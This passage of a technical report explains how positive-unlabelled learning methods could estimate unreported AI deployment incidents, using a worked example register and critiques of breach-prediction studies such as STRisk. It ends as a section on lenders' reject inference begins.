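An analyst can assemble PU data in two ways. In a *one-sample* design, all the cases come from a single list, and some of the positives on it are labelled. The example register has this design. In a *two-sample* design (also called case-control), the positives and the unlabelled cases come from separate sources. For example, an analyst might compare 500 incidents from a public database with a government inventory of AI systems, without matching incidents to systems.

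The difference matters because the analyst chooses how many positives to collect in a two-sample design. In the register, there are 190 reports among 10,000 deployments, so πc is 0.019 and anyone who learns c can calculate π. The ratio of 500 incidents to the size of a separate inventory does not give πc, and Elkan and Noto note that prevalence cannot be identified from it even under SCAR.

The unlabelled cases also differ between the two designs. In a two-sample design they represent all deployments, so a share π of them had an incident. In a one-sample design the reported incidents are removed, and Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, give the share of positives among the remaining cases as (1 − c)π / (1 − cπ). For the register this is 0.081 / 0.981, or 8.3%, which corresponds to the 810 hidden positives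 among 9,810 blank lines. This is close to the 10% among all deployments because few incidents were reported. If π were 50% and c were 80%, only 17% of the blank lines would be positives, and a method that assumed 50% would make large errors.

### Training without negatives

Most classifiers learn by reducing an average penalty for wrong answers, called the *risk*. With a fully labelled dataset, the risk of a rule h is

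R(h) = π R_P⁺(h) + (1 − π) R_N⁻(h)

Here R_P⁺ is the average penalty on positive cases for failing to call them positive, and R_N⁻ is the average penalty on negative cases for failing to call them negative. An incident register has no confirmed negatives from which to calculate R_N⁻. But the whole list of deployments is a mixture of positives and negatives, so the analyst can treat every deployment as a negative and then subtract the part due to positives:

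(1 − π) R_N⁻(h) = R_U⁻(h) − π R_P⁻(h)

R_U⁻ is the average penalty if every deployment on the list were truly negative, and R_P⁻ is the same penalty averaged over positives only. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) starts from this formula, which others had developed for the two-sample design, and takes π as known.

For example, a rule might flag every public-facing deployment. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, its risk is its error rate. The unlabelled sample is the whole list of 10,000, and π is 0.10.

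| Term | What it measures | From the 190 reports | From all 1,000 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| π R_P⁺ | Incidents the rule misses | 0.10 × 30/190 = 0.016 | 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.060 |
| R_U⁻ | All flagged deployments, treated as false alarms | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| − π R_P⁻ | Refund for flagged deployments that did have an incident | −0.10 × 160/190 = −0.084 | −0.10 × 0.40 = −0.040 |
| **Risk** | | **0.332** | **0.420** |

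The formula needs no negatives, and with a representative sample of incidents it gives the correct error rate of 42%. With the register's reports it gives 33%, because public-facing incidents are overrepresented among them. Based on those reports, the rule appears to catch 84% of incidents, but it actually catches 40%.

Kiryo and colleagues dealt with a different fault, which arises when a flexible classifier, such as a large neural network, memorises the labelled cases. Suppose a classifier flags the 190 deployments with a report and nothing else. It misses none of the reported incidents, so the first term is zero. It flags 1.9% of the list, and the amount subtracted is the full 10%. The estimated error rate is therefore 0 + 1.9% − 10% = −8.1%, which is impossible. The true error rate is 8.1%, since the classifier misses all 810 hidden positives. Training that minimises the estimated error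 rate will push the classifier towards this useless solution.

Their remedy is to stop the estimated penalty on negatives from falling below zero:

R(h) = π R_P⁺(h) + max{0, R_U⁻(h) − π R_P⁻(h)}

When the part inside the brackets falls too far below zero on a batch of training data, the algorithm takes a step that raises it. In one demonstration, a network was trained to separate even from odd handwritten digits using 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. Under the original formula, the training risk went below zero while performance on new images got worse. The non-negative version ended with the lowest risk on new images, below even that of a network trained on 100 positives and 50 confirmed negatives.

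Plentiful unlabelled data can therefore be more useful than a few confirmed negatives. According to an earlier theoretical result that Kiryo and colleagues cite, the two are equally useful when π/√n_P + 1/√n_U equals (1 − π)/√n_N, where n_P, n_U and n_N are the numbers of positives, unlabelled cases and negatives. With 190 reports and 10,000 deployments, it would take about 2,700 confirmed clean deployments to match the unlabelled data. But the comparison holds only if the reports are a random sample of incidents, and a regulator that inspected 2,700 deployments would learn a great deal about whether they are.

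Incidents are also rarer than even digits, which make up half of that dataset. When π is small, the term for missed positives almost vanishes and the unlabelled cases dominate training. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (Zavitsanos and Paliouras, 2026) changes the penalty so that cases the classifier already gets right count for little and difficult ones count for more. The method achieved state-of-the-art results on 14 public datasets, and the paper then applies it to financial misstatements. That task resembles incident reporting more than most in this field, because companies have reasons to conceal misstatements and the authorities have the resources to investigate only some of them. But the classifier still learns from the reports that exist, so the new penalty can't correct for kinds of deployment whose incidents are seldom reported.

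### Assumptions that would fix prevalence

Kiryo and colleagues' method requires the prevalence, π, as an input, but the register alone does not identify it. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* lists the assumptions researchers add to make π identifiable, from strongest to weakest.

The strongest assumption is that the classes are separable, meaning that the features determine whether a case is positive. This is reasonable for handwritten digits, since almost any reader can tell a 4 from a 5. For AI deployments, it would mean that two shops running the same chatbot for the same number of customers always have the same record of incidents. That is false, because one shop can have an incident by chance when the other doesn't. Features that included the system's internal logs could determine whether an incident occurred, but an analyst with the logs could look for the incident directly.

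The analyst can still estimate c if one region of the data contains only positives, because the share of cases reported in that region equals c. For example, a faulty model update might cause an incident at all 60 deployments that install it. If 15 of them report it, the reporting rate is 25%. To apply this rate to the rest of the list, the analyst must assume that organisations report other incidents at the same rate. But they probably report a fault that affected 60 organisations and made the news more often than one bad answer from one chatbot.

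*Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) shows how to actively search for such a region. Its algorithm keeps a set of classifiers that agree with the labels so far and requests labels for cases they all classify as positive. The share of those cases that come back positive is its estimate of the label rate. A regulator could do something similar by questioning organisations that certainly had an incident and counting how many admit it. This would measure how often organisations admit incidents when asked, which may differ from how often they report them unprompted.

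The weakest assumption on the list, *irreducibility*, requires that the negatives are not a mixture that contains the positives' distribution. The example register violates it. Public-facing systems make up 40% of the deployments with an incident and 40% of those without, so the two groups have the same distribution of features. The stronger assumptions all imply irreducibility, so they fail as well. No classifier could rank the deployments on this register by risk, because public-facing systems and the rest have the same risk, and the difference between blank lines comes entirely from reporting.

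The remaining option is to assume a parametric form, such as the logistic curves that Łazęcka and colleagues used. To check that AI incidents follow the assumed curve, an analyst would need the true statuses of deployments of many sizes, and could then estimate prevalence directly from those statuses.

### Weighting reports by their propensity

Under the selected-at-random (SAR) assumption, the chance of a report may vary with the features. If the analyst knows e(x), the correction is simple. Bekker and colleagues let each reported incident stand for 1/e(x) incidents, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PUe*, build on that approach. The extra incidents must come from somewhere, so each report also removes 1/e(x) − 1 deployments from the negatives. In the register this recovers the truth exactly:

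| | Public-facing | Internal |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 160 | 30 |
| Incidents that each report stands for, 1/e(x) | 2.5 | 20 |
| **Estimated incidents** | **400** | **600** |
| Blank lines | 3,840 | 5,970 |
| Blank lines reclassified as incidents | 240 | 570 |
| **Estimated clean deployments** | **3,600** | **5,400** |

The same weights repair the risk calculation above. Weighted reports are 40% public-facing, and the estimated error rate of the rule becomes 42%.

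These figures use expected numbers of reports, but actual numbers vary, and each internal report adds 20 incidents to the estimate. The number of internal reports has a standard deviation of about 5, so the estimate of 600 internal incidents has a standard deviation of about 107. Mistakes in e(x) matter most where e(x) is small. If the true reporting rate for internal deployments was 5% but an analyst assumed 2.5%, they would estimate 1,200 internal incidents instead of 600. The same error of 2.5 percentage points for public-facing deployments would change the estimate from 400 to 427.

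The propensity e(x) is hard to find because the formula that *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) derives for it requires the probability of an incident. Wang, Chen and colleagues warn that one existing method tends to underestimate propensities, or to give labelled cases a value near 1 and unlabelled cases a value near 0. Their own version rescales the weights to add up to 1, so that an error common to all propensities cancels out, but the total number of incidents then has to come from a known π. It also estimates e(x) with a neural network trained to separate labelled from unlabelled cases, with a penalty that keeps the sum of the estimates close to the number of labels.

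A network trained in that way estimates g(x), the report rate. This is a good substitute for e(x) when the features identify positives with certainty, as with clear images, but otherwise it can mislead. Weighting each report by 1/g(x) makes the reports resemble the whole list of deployments, regardless of which deployments had incidents. In the register, 40% of the weighted reports come from public-facing deployments, the same share as in the list, and by luck this is also the share of incidents. World B has the same reports, so the procedure would also give 40% there, although 84% of its incidents were at public-facing deployments.

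The experiments by Wang, Chen and colleagues fit this explanation. They added their weights to several existing methods and tested them on data with uneven labelling. Adding the weights to Kiryo and colleagues' non-negative method raised accuracy from 87.8% to 92.5% on handwritten digits and from 82.5% to 83.3% on small photographs. On data from an Alzheimer's disease study, where the classes are much harder to tell apart, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 69.4%, less than the variation between runs. AI incidents are surely more like the Alzheimer's data than the digits.

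### Clustering the reported cases

*Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (Kumar and Lambert, 2023) presents a method for estimating how many of the unlabelled cases are positive, without requiring π or e(x) to be known. Despite the name, the method deals with reporting that depends on the features, which is the SAR assumption in this report's terms.

The method's core step is called PULSCAR. A classifier first scores every case by how much it resembles the labelled ones. If hidden positives resemble labelled positives, then a share α of the unlabelled cases has the same score distribution as the labelled cases, and the rest are negatives. The number of negatives can't be below zero at any score, which limits how large α can be. PULSCAR takes roughly the largest α allowed. This estimate is correct if some range of scores contains no negatives, and too high otherwise.

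When reporting rates differ, one distribution no longer fits all the positives. PULSNAR clusters the labelled positives using the features that best separate them from the unlabelled cases. It then runs PULSCAR on each cluster against all the unlabelled cases and adds up the results. One simulation had five subtypes of positive, equally common among the labelled cases but occurring in the ratio 1:2:4:8:16 among the hidden ones. PULSNAR, unlike the rival methods, came close to the true share of positives at every level tested.

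Less informative features can inflate the estimate, as the example register shows. Public-facing systems account for 84% of reports and 39% of blank lines, so α can be at most 0.39/0.84, or 46%. An exact version of PULSCAR, without the smoothing that the software applies, would estimate about 4,560 hidden positives instead of 810. Clustering would raise the estimate further, to all 9,810 blank lines. Public-facing reports form one cluster and internal reports another. Within each cluster, nothing distinguishes the reports from the blank lines of the same type, so all 3,840 public-facing and 5,970 internal blank lines could be hidden positives.

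The method's estimate can also be too low. According to the journal version of *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, this will often happen if a hidden subtype has no similar cases among the labelled ones. The lender whose model penalised certain postcodes would belong to a subtype with no reports. Kumar and Lambert also acknowledge that the user must know in advance whether SCAR holds, because their way of choosing the number of clusters always gives more than one.

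#### Results from medical records

PULSNAR's most serious tests have been on medical records, where a patient with no diagnosis code is like a deployment with no reported incident. Kumar, Moomtaheen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Opioid Use Disorder in Health Claims Data With Positive Unlabeled Learning*, applied it to 3.3 million insured Americans who had filled an opioid prescription. Doctors had recorded opioid use disorder for 1.35% of them. PULSNAR found three clusters and estimated the true figure at 5.08%, which would mean that 73.5% of cases had no code. The 95% interval for the share of uncoded patients with the disorder is narrow, from 3.76% to 3.80%, but it reflects only how much the estimate varied when the analysis was repeated. The study compared its total with other published estimates and did not check individual patients.

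Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues (2026) later checked this in *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans’ Electronic Health Records Using Positive and Unlabeled Learning*, using the records of 1.3 million US veterans, 1.85% of whom had a code for self-harm. Changing the assumption raised the estimated share of hidden cases among veterans without a code about fivefold, from 1.65% under SCAR to 8.77% with 14 clusters.

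Four reviewers then read the charts of 97 veterans without a code, one for each percentage point of estimated probability from 1% to 97%. The model's probabilities implied 48 cases of self-harm, and the reviewers found 39. After lowering the probabilities to match, the researchers put the hidden share at 6.18%, with an interval from 4.1% to 8.74%. PULSNAR's original estimate was therefore too high, though much closer to the adjusted figure than the SCAR estimate was. The adjustment assumes that the same correction applies at every level of probability, but the review covered only a few people with low probabilities, and most veterans without a code must have had low probabilities.

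The model was less impressive at ranking veterans than at estimating the total. It scored a veteran with self-harm in the chart higher than one without it 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The four reviewers unanimously found self-harm in only four of the charts of the 23 veterans with an estimated probability above 75%, and unanimously found none in seven. Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues point out that the model used only coded data while the reviewers read the doctors' notes, and that the charts were not a random sample, which makes the comparison harsh. Still, the model had 24,625 labelled cases and 159,049 features to choose from, whereas a register with 190 reports divided into 14 clusters would have an average of about 14 reports per cluster.

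### Testing for random selection

If an analyst could test whether SCAR holds, the choice of method would be easier. It matters in both directions, because a SAR method can lose accuracy when reporting is in fact uniform. In one comparison in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, a SCAR method classified 81% of a set of photographs correctly and a SAR method 72%, when every positive had the same 50% chance of a label. (On two of the seven datasets the SAR method did slightly better.)

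Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, who wrote that paper, base their test on the fact that under SCAR the labelled positives have the same distribution of features as all positives. Since nobody can see all the positives, the test has to construct a stand-in:

1. Take π from another source, and calculate c as the share of labelled cases divided by π.
2. Train a classifier to separate labelled from unlabelled cases. Combine the labelled cases with the highest-scoring unlabelled ones until the set contains a share π of all cases.
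3. Measure how far the features of the labelled cases differ from those of this set.
4. Assign artificial labels within the set at random, each case having probability c, and measure the difference again. Repeat many times.
5. Reject SCAR if the real difference is larger than nearly all the artificial ones.

Suppose the analyst knows that π is 0.10 for the example register, so the set needs 1,000 deployments. It consists of the 190 with reports and the 810 highest-scoring blank lines, all of which are public-facing. The set therefore has 970 public-facing deployments and 30 internal ones. If labels were assigned at random at a rate of 19%, about six of the internal deployments would have one. In fact all 30 have reports, so the test decisively rejects SCAR.

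The test correctly rejects SCAR here, but for the wrong reason. The stand-in set suggests that internal incidents are reported unusually often, when they are reported one-eighth as often as public-facing ones. World B has the same features, reports and π, so the test must also reject SCAR there, even though SCAR is true in World B. The paper's guarantee against false rejections applies when the stand-in set matches the real positives. This requires the highest-scoring cases to be the positive ones, which may not be true among AI deployments with similar features.

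### When severity affects reporting

All these methods assume that the chance of a report depends at most on the deployment's features, which do not include severity. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* calls modelling impossible when reporting also depends on something outside the features, as it would if severity mattered. That is true of most practical attempts to learn e(x) from reports, but it is too strong for the weighting method when e(x) comes from another source.

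In the earlier example of 400 public-facing incidents, 60% of mild incidents and 20% of severe ones are reported. The deployments can be split into two sectors of 2,000 each. Retail has 150 mild incidents and 50 severe ones, and health care has 50 mild and 150 severe.

| | Retail | Health care |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 200 | 200 |
| Reports | 100 | 60 |
| Average reporting rate | 50% | 30% |
| Estimate if the analyst uses 40% for both | 250 | 150 |
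| Estimate if the analyst uses each sector's own rate | 200 | 200 |
| Hidden severe incidents | 40 | 120 |

An analyst who knows each sector's average reporting rate gets both counts right without knowing the severity of any incident, because e(x) already averages over mild and severe cases. Using a single rate for both sectors makes retail look riskier. SCAR methods therefore fail whenever the mix of severities differs between kinds of deployment, while known-propensity weighting still estimates the number of incidents correctly. Severity still distorts any estimate of harm, however. Allocating inspectors by the correct counts would send slightly more to health care, where 7.2% of blank lines hide an incident compared with 5.3% in retail, but health care has three times as many hidden severe incidents.

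Clustering helps only if the features indicate severity. In medical records they often do, since a serious case of self-harm may come with codes for poisoning or injury. The sector and size of a deployment reveal much less about how bad an incident was. The SCAR test compares only features, so it would not detect a problem if the mix of severities were the same in every sector, even though the reports would still be mostly of mild incidents.

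### Misleading benchmarks

Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to which PU method would work best on an incident register. Wang, Wu and colleagues built what they describe as the first benchmark for comparing PU methods under uniform conditions, and found that many earlier papers had chosen their settings using a validation set that included confirmed negatives. Someone with a real PU problem has no confirmed negatives, and could train an ordinary classifier if they had them.

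Earlier comparisons also tended to mix the two designs. Researchers tested methods meant for separate samples on one-sample data, where they overestimate the number of positives among the unlabelled cases, and their performance fell significantly. Subtracting only the positives that remain unlabelled, a share (1 − c)π of all cases instead of π, corrects this. In the fairer comparison, no method was best on every dataset or measure, and some of the early, simple ones did well, so a regulator has little reason to prefer a method just because it is new.

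Wang, Wu and colleagues recommend choosing between classifiers with measures that need only positives and unlabelled cases, such as the chance that a labelled positive scores higher than an unlabelled case. They prove that, on average, the classifier that does better on this measure is also better at separating true positives from negatives, provided every positive is equally likely to be labelled. In the example register, ranking public-facing deployments first scores 0.73 on this measure, but only 0.50 against the true statuses, which is no better than chance. Among the blank lines, where the inspectors will go, it scores 0.45.

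## Correcting the labels before training

Positive-unlabelled methods treat a blank line as a deployment of unknown status. An analyst can instead record every blank as "no incident" and correct for the labels that are wrong, either by adjusting the penalties in training so that the errors cancel out on average, or by looking for labels that seem wrong and changing them. A study of hacking breaches that changed its labels reported almost perfect predictions, so an analyst of AI incidents might be tempted to copy its method.

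### Adjusting the penalties

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, consider labels that flip at random, at a rate that depends only on the true class. Let ρ₁ be the share of true positives that the data record as negatives, and ρ₀ the share of true negatives that they record as positives. For any one prediction, let L₁ be the penalty if the deployment had an incident and L₀ the penalty if it had none. The corrected penalties are:

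- for a recorded positive, [(1 − ρ₀)L₁ − ρ₁L₀] / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)
- for a recorded negative, [(1 − ρ₁)L₀ − ρ₀L₁] / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)

If every report describes a real incident, ρ₀ is zero, so the penalty is L₀ for a blank line and (L₁ − ρ₁L₀) / (1 − ρ₁) for a reported deployment.

In the example register, 810 of the 1,000 incidents went unreported, so ρ₁ is 0.81 and the penalty for a reported deployment is 5.26L₁ − 4.26L₀. Each report counts as about five incidents (1/0.19) and cancels about four blanks. A deployment that had an incident has a 19% chance of a report and an 81% chance of a blank, so its average penalty is 0.19 × (5.26L₁ − 4.26L₀) + 0.81 × L₀. The L₀ terms cancel and leave L₁, the penalty the true label would have given.

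But the terms cancel only if every incident has the same 19% chance of a report. One of the proofs by Natarajan and colleagues shows that with one-sided errors

P(S = 1 | x) = (1 − ρ₁) × P(Y = 1 | x)

Since 1 − ρ₁ is the label frequency c, this is the SCAR relation in different notation. The correction therefore produces the same error as dividing by c, and assigns most of the incidents to public-facing deployments. Separate flip rates of 60% and 95% for the two groups would give the right numbers, but those rates are 1 − e(x), which the analyst doesn't know.

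Real incidents are unlikely to be disclosed at a constant rate. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public, with disclosure biased by revenue, industry and type of incident. Natarajan and colleagues leave to future work the harder cases in which label errors depend on the individual example or an adversary chooses them. A company that hides its worst incidents produces errors that resemble both kinds.

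The theory also assumes that the flip rates are known. In experiments, Natarajan and colleagues tuned the rates on the noisy data and found that classification accuracy usually fell little when they deliberately set the rates wrong. Estimated totals are much more sensitive to these errors, as the earlier calculations with a range of reporting rates showed.

Their second method weights the ordinary penalties so that missing a recorded positive is penalised more than a false alarm. With the register's flip rate, the best rule under these weights flags a deployment only if its report rate exceeds 9.5%, the level at which an incident becomes more likely than not. Neither kind of deployment reaches that level, so the rule flags nothing. This is the most accurate yes-or-no answer when one deployment in ten has an incident, but it gives inspectors no deployments to check.

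### Finding suspect labels

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, look for individual labels that are probably wrong. Their method works with any classifier that produces probability scores:

1. Train the classifier on the labels as they stand, and score each case with a version that did not see that case in training.
2. For each class, average the scores for that class over all the cases with its label. The average is the threshold for the class.
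3. Flag a case if its score for the other class reaches that class's threshold. If a case reaches both thresholds, assign it to the class with the higher score.
4. Remove the flagged cases and train again, giving more weight to the remaining cases to make up for the missing ones.

The thresholds adapt to rare classes. In the example register, the highest score for "had an incident" is 0.04, so a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would flag no blank lines. The average score of the 190 reported deployments is 0.034, which is also the estimate of c from Elkan and Noto's method. The table shows the result of using 0.034 as the threshold.

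| | Blank public-facing | Blank internal |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 3,840 | 5,970 |
| Score for "had an incident" | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| Lines flagged | 3,840 | 0 |
| Hidden positives | 240 | 570 |

The method flags every blank public-facing line and no blank internal ones. Only 6.3% of the flagged lines are hidden positives, compared with 8.3% of all blank lines, so an inspector would find more hidden positives by choosing blank lines at random. The full method also checks recorded positives, and it would flag all 30 internal reports as errors because their score for "no incident" is 0.995, above that class's threshold of 0.981.

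The high flip rate does not cause this problem. Suppose the features revealed exactly which deployments had an incident, and each incident had a 19% chance of being reported. The classifier would give all 1,000 deployments with an incident a score of 0.19 and all the others a score of zero. The threshold would be 0.19, so the method would find all 810 hidden positives. Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under conditions like these, their method finds exactly the labels that are wrong, and that it tolerates some error in the scores. Like Natarajan and colleagues, they assume that the flip rate depends only on the true class.

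Photographs nearly meet the first condition. One example in *Confident Learning* is a picture of a dog labelled "fox", and the picture still shows a dog. AI deployments don't meet that condition, for the reasons given earlier.

An analyst can remove a flagged case, as Northcutt and colleagues do, or send it to human reviewers who can overrule the algorithm, as *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) does. Flipping the label without a review is riskier, because it records the classifier's guess as fact.

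Tanaka, Ikami and Aizawa (2021), in *A Novel Perspective for Positive-Unlabeled Learning via Noisy Labels*, give every unlabelled case a starting label equal to the prevalence, such as 0.10, instead of flipping labels outright. They then repeatedly replace each of these labels with the average of a neural network's recent predictions. On handwritten digits, the error rate was 3.7%, compared with 4.7% when the starting labels were zero. However, the method requires a known prevalence, and the network still learns what a positive looks like from the reported cases.

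### STRisk: flipping labels in breach data

In *STRisk*, Hammouchi, Nejjari and colleagues (2024) applied label correction to hacking breaches at American organisations. They took 795 victims from two public breach databases, covering January 2016 to September 2019. They drew a comparison group of 3,016 organisations at random from the registry of North American internet addresses, excluding known victims. They recognised that some of the 3,016 might have had an unreported breach.

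Each organisation had a technical profile, with measures such as open network ports, expired security certificates and blacklisted addresses, and a social profile based on Twitter, including the number of mentions, likes and retweets and the tone of the tweets. Six classifiers scored the presumed non-victims, and Hammouchi and colleagues relabelled 347 of them as victims. They chose an ordinary cut-off of 0.5 over the confident-learning threshold because they had found more errors with it in a trial. They then trained new classifiers on 70% of the corrected data and tested them on the other 30%.

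The best single classifier had an AUC (area under the curve) of 98.4%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 50%. The classifier found 95% of the victims and wrongly flagged 6% of the non-victims.

#### Testing against corrected labels

Hammouchi and colleagues split the data into training and test sets only after correcting the labels, so the test labels included flipped ones. Of the 1,142 organisations they counted as victims, 347 had that label only because classifiers using the same features had classified them as victims. A new classifier using those features will tend to classify them the same way. Flipping also removes the organisations that looked most like victims from the negatives, where flagging them would have counted as a false alarm.

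In the example register, relabelling all 3,840 blank public-facing lines as positive gives 4,030 positives, of which 4,000 are public-facing. A classifier that ranks public-facing deployments first has an AUC of 99.6% against these corrected labels. The same ranking has an AUC of 73% against the original reports and 50% against the true statuses.

One comparison in *STRisk* fits this pattern. CatBoost, another of the classifiers, had an AUC of 98.3% when trained on the corrected labels and 97.7% when trained on the original ones. Both results appear in a table of performance on "noise free data", so both tests probably used the corrected labels. If so, CatBoost predicted the corrected labels almost perfectly even when trained on the original ones, because very similar classifiers had made the corrections.

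#### Hiding known victims

To check the correction, Hammouchi and colleagues relabelled a random tenth of the known victims as non-victims and counted how many the classifiers found. They repeated this ten times. The six classifiers combined found 82% with the 0.5 threshold and 77% with the confident-learning threshold. Logistic regression alone found only 12% with either threshold.

This test measures only detection. The trial included no confirmed non-victims, so a rule that labelled every organisation a victim would score 100%. Comparing cut-offs in this way also favours the more lenient one, however many false alarms it produces.

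Because the relabelled victims were a random sample of reported ones, the trial also satisfied SCAR by design. Real unreported victims may be smaller, less closely watched or better at keeping quiet than reported ones. In the example register, a random tenth of the 190 reports would contain about 16 public-facing deployments and three internal ones. The confident-learning threshold would flag all 16 and none of the three, a detection rate of 84%, but it flags only 240 of the 810 real hidden positives, or 30%.

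#### Publicity in the features

Hammouchi and colleagues collected tweets from the whole period, so a victim's profile could include reactions to its own breach. Their two sample tweets about victims mention voter records for sale on the dark web and a backdoor that hackers had planted in server software, while the two about non-victims mention medical trials and fuel cells. Some of the technical data had a similar problem. The port scans began in March 2017, so for a 2016 breach they show the victim's network only after the attack.

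Adding the Twitter data and a few other features to the technical ones raised the AUC by 12 percentage points. It also let the classifier identify 86 victims that it had missed with the technical features alone. Tweets about those 86 had a median of 1.15 retweets, compared with 0.49 across the whole dataset. Hammouchi and colleagues suggest that social media attention may attract hackers. But news of a breach also attracts retweets, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

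If the classifier learned to recognise publicity, it would be worst at finding unreported breaches, which is what the correction was meant for, because they normally produce no tweets about the breach. The trial with hidden victims wouldn't reveal this weakness, because it changed the victims' labels but kept all their tweets.

#### Predicting later breaches

A further test avoided some of these problems. Hammouchi and colleagues collected breaches from March 2020 to March 2021 and gave CatBoost only data from before each breach. It identified 43% of the victims from three months of data and 71% from six months, compared with 93% in the main test.

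The percentages are exactly three sevenths and five sevenths, which suggests a sample of seven or a small multiple of seven, though the paper doesn't give the number. The test included only victims, so it has no false-positive rate. The improvement from three months to six may also come from the longer window rather than better prediction. Several features are running totals, such as the number of mentions, and the classifier was trained on totals from nearly four years. A longer window brings any organisation's totals closer to those in training, so it might raise the scores of non-victims too.

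#### The noise rate

*STRisk* gives the noise rate as 11%, in a table whose heading describes the probability of each recorded label given the true one. The entries don't fit that heading. For true victims, the probabilities of the two possible recorded labels should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.11. The figure of 0.11 matches a different calculation:

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
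| What share of presumed non-victims did the classifiers judge to be victims? | 347 / 3,016 | 11.5% |
| What share of judged victims had no report? | 347 / 1,142 | 30.4% |

The loss correction needs the second of these rates, 0.304, because ρ₁ is the share of true positives that the data record as negatives. A rate of 0.11 would raise the count from the 795 reported victims to 893, while 0.304 raises it to 1,142, which matches the study's total.

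The 30% depends on how many presumed non-victims the researchers sampled, so it is not an estimate of how many breaches go unreported in the country. They chose about four for each victim. If they had chosen eight, and the classifiers had again flipped the labels of 11.5% of them, the 30% would have been 47%.

#### What the study does establish

The study recognised a problem that most earlier work on breach prediction had ignored. Its trial also shows that tree-based classifiers can recover most hidden victims when those victims resemble the reported ones, although publicity may have made this easier. Technical features alone gave an AUC of 86%. The test labels inflate that figure too, but it fits earlier evidence that poor network management is associated with reported breaches. Nobody checked whether any of the 347 organisations had been breached, so we don't know whether the correction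 was mostly right.

### Breach prediction since STRisk

Most later studies do not correct the labels. *Applications of Positive Unlabeled (PU) and Negative Unlabeled (NU) Learning in Cybersecurity* (Dilworth and Gudla, 2024) describes positive-unlabelled learning as relatively underexplored in the field, and it remains so in recent work on breach prediction.

Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025), in *Scoring the Unscorables*, predict breaches from the software that an organisation's website uses. Their negatives are 3,971 websites with no known breach, and they don't correct for unreported breaches. Their classifier reached an AUC of 92.3% for incidents from one public database, but a classifier given only each organisation's business sector reached 90.7%, because that database contains so many schools and universities. Much of the apparent accuracy in such studies can come from differences between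 the sources of victims and non-victims. Sarabi and colleagues acknowledge that their breach data over-represent larger organisations and sectors with stricter reporting rules.

They also visited the websites after the breaches, so they avoid calling their results forecasts. When they repeated the work with archived pages from before each breach, performance fell. They attribute this to gaps in the archive, and performance did fall by nearly as much when they limited the newer data to the features available in the archive.

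In *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models*, Fesenko, Harel and colleagues (2026) count an incident only if somebody reports it within a set time, usually 30 days. The classifier therefore predicts reports, and "no report" is the correct label for an unreported breach. An insurer or regulator who wants to know about breaches still has to assume that reports represent them. The researchers rely on disclosure laws to make the data more complete.

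They are more careful about time. They use only inputs from before the forecast date. They also corrected the dates of 4,700 incidents, by a median of 25 days, because some records gave the date of a news article rather than the date of the incident. In a manual check of 48 records, the corrections raised the share of correct dates from 77% to 92%. Their best AUC, 81.3%, came from using both news and network data.

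| | Treatment of unreported breaches | Inputs from before the breach only? | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammouchi and colleagues | Flips 347 presumed non-victims | No, except in the test on later breaches | 98.5% |
| Sarabi and colleagues | Counts them as non-victims | No, except in the test with archived pages | 94.9% |
| Fesenko and colleagues | Predicts reports instead | Yes | 81.3% |

The studies use different data and periods, so the last column can't be used to rank the methods. Still, the lowest figure comes from the study that most carefully excluded later information.

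Dates would need even more care for AI incidents. An analyst might use press mentions or online complaints as features, but only those from before the harm began. Databases often date AI incidents months after the harm started, so using everything up to the listed date would include complaints about the incident itself.

Adding more features doesn't solve the problem of missing reports. Because companies are reluctant to disclose breaches, Guo, Zhang and Quan (2025), in *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors*, combine several databases and add 527 facts about each company, including customer reviews. This improves their models' predictions of recorded incidents, but a company with many reviews may be better known, and so more likely to have its breaches recorded.

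According to *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026), the security rating company BitSight states that firms with its lowest scores are five times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as those with its highest. That ratio combines the risk of a breach with the chance that it is disclosed, so it has the same ambiguity as the eightfold difference between public-facing and internal AI in the example register.

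*A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) uses better labels instead of correcting poor ones. Its data come from a security company that monitors clients' computers, so an incident can appear in the data even if the client never publishes it. Over 12 weeks, the company recorded incidents on 0.134% of 110,924 machines, or about 149. Its monitoring can still miss attacks, and the 23 organisations in the data had all chosen to pay for it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the logs of a company that hosts or monitors systems for many deployers, which would record some of the incidents those deployers never report.

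## Modelling the incident and its disclosure together

Lenders have a simpler missing-data problem than breach researchers because they know exactly whose outcomes are missing, namely those of the applicants they refused. Estimating those outcomes is called *reject inference*. At least two lenders have accepted people they would normally refuse, which let researchers check how well the methods work. Economists who study fraud and tax evasion work with data more like an incident register, and they model the offence and its detection with two linked equations.

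### Three ways to fill in refused applicants

Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants with its current model and sorts them into two bands.

| | Safer band | Riskier band |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Accepted | 400 | 100 |
| Accepted and defaulted | 20 (5%) | 20 (20%) |
| Refused | 100 | 400 |

Of the 500 accepted applicants, 8% defaulted. The lender wants the rate for all 1,000.

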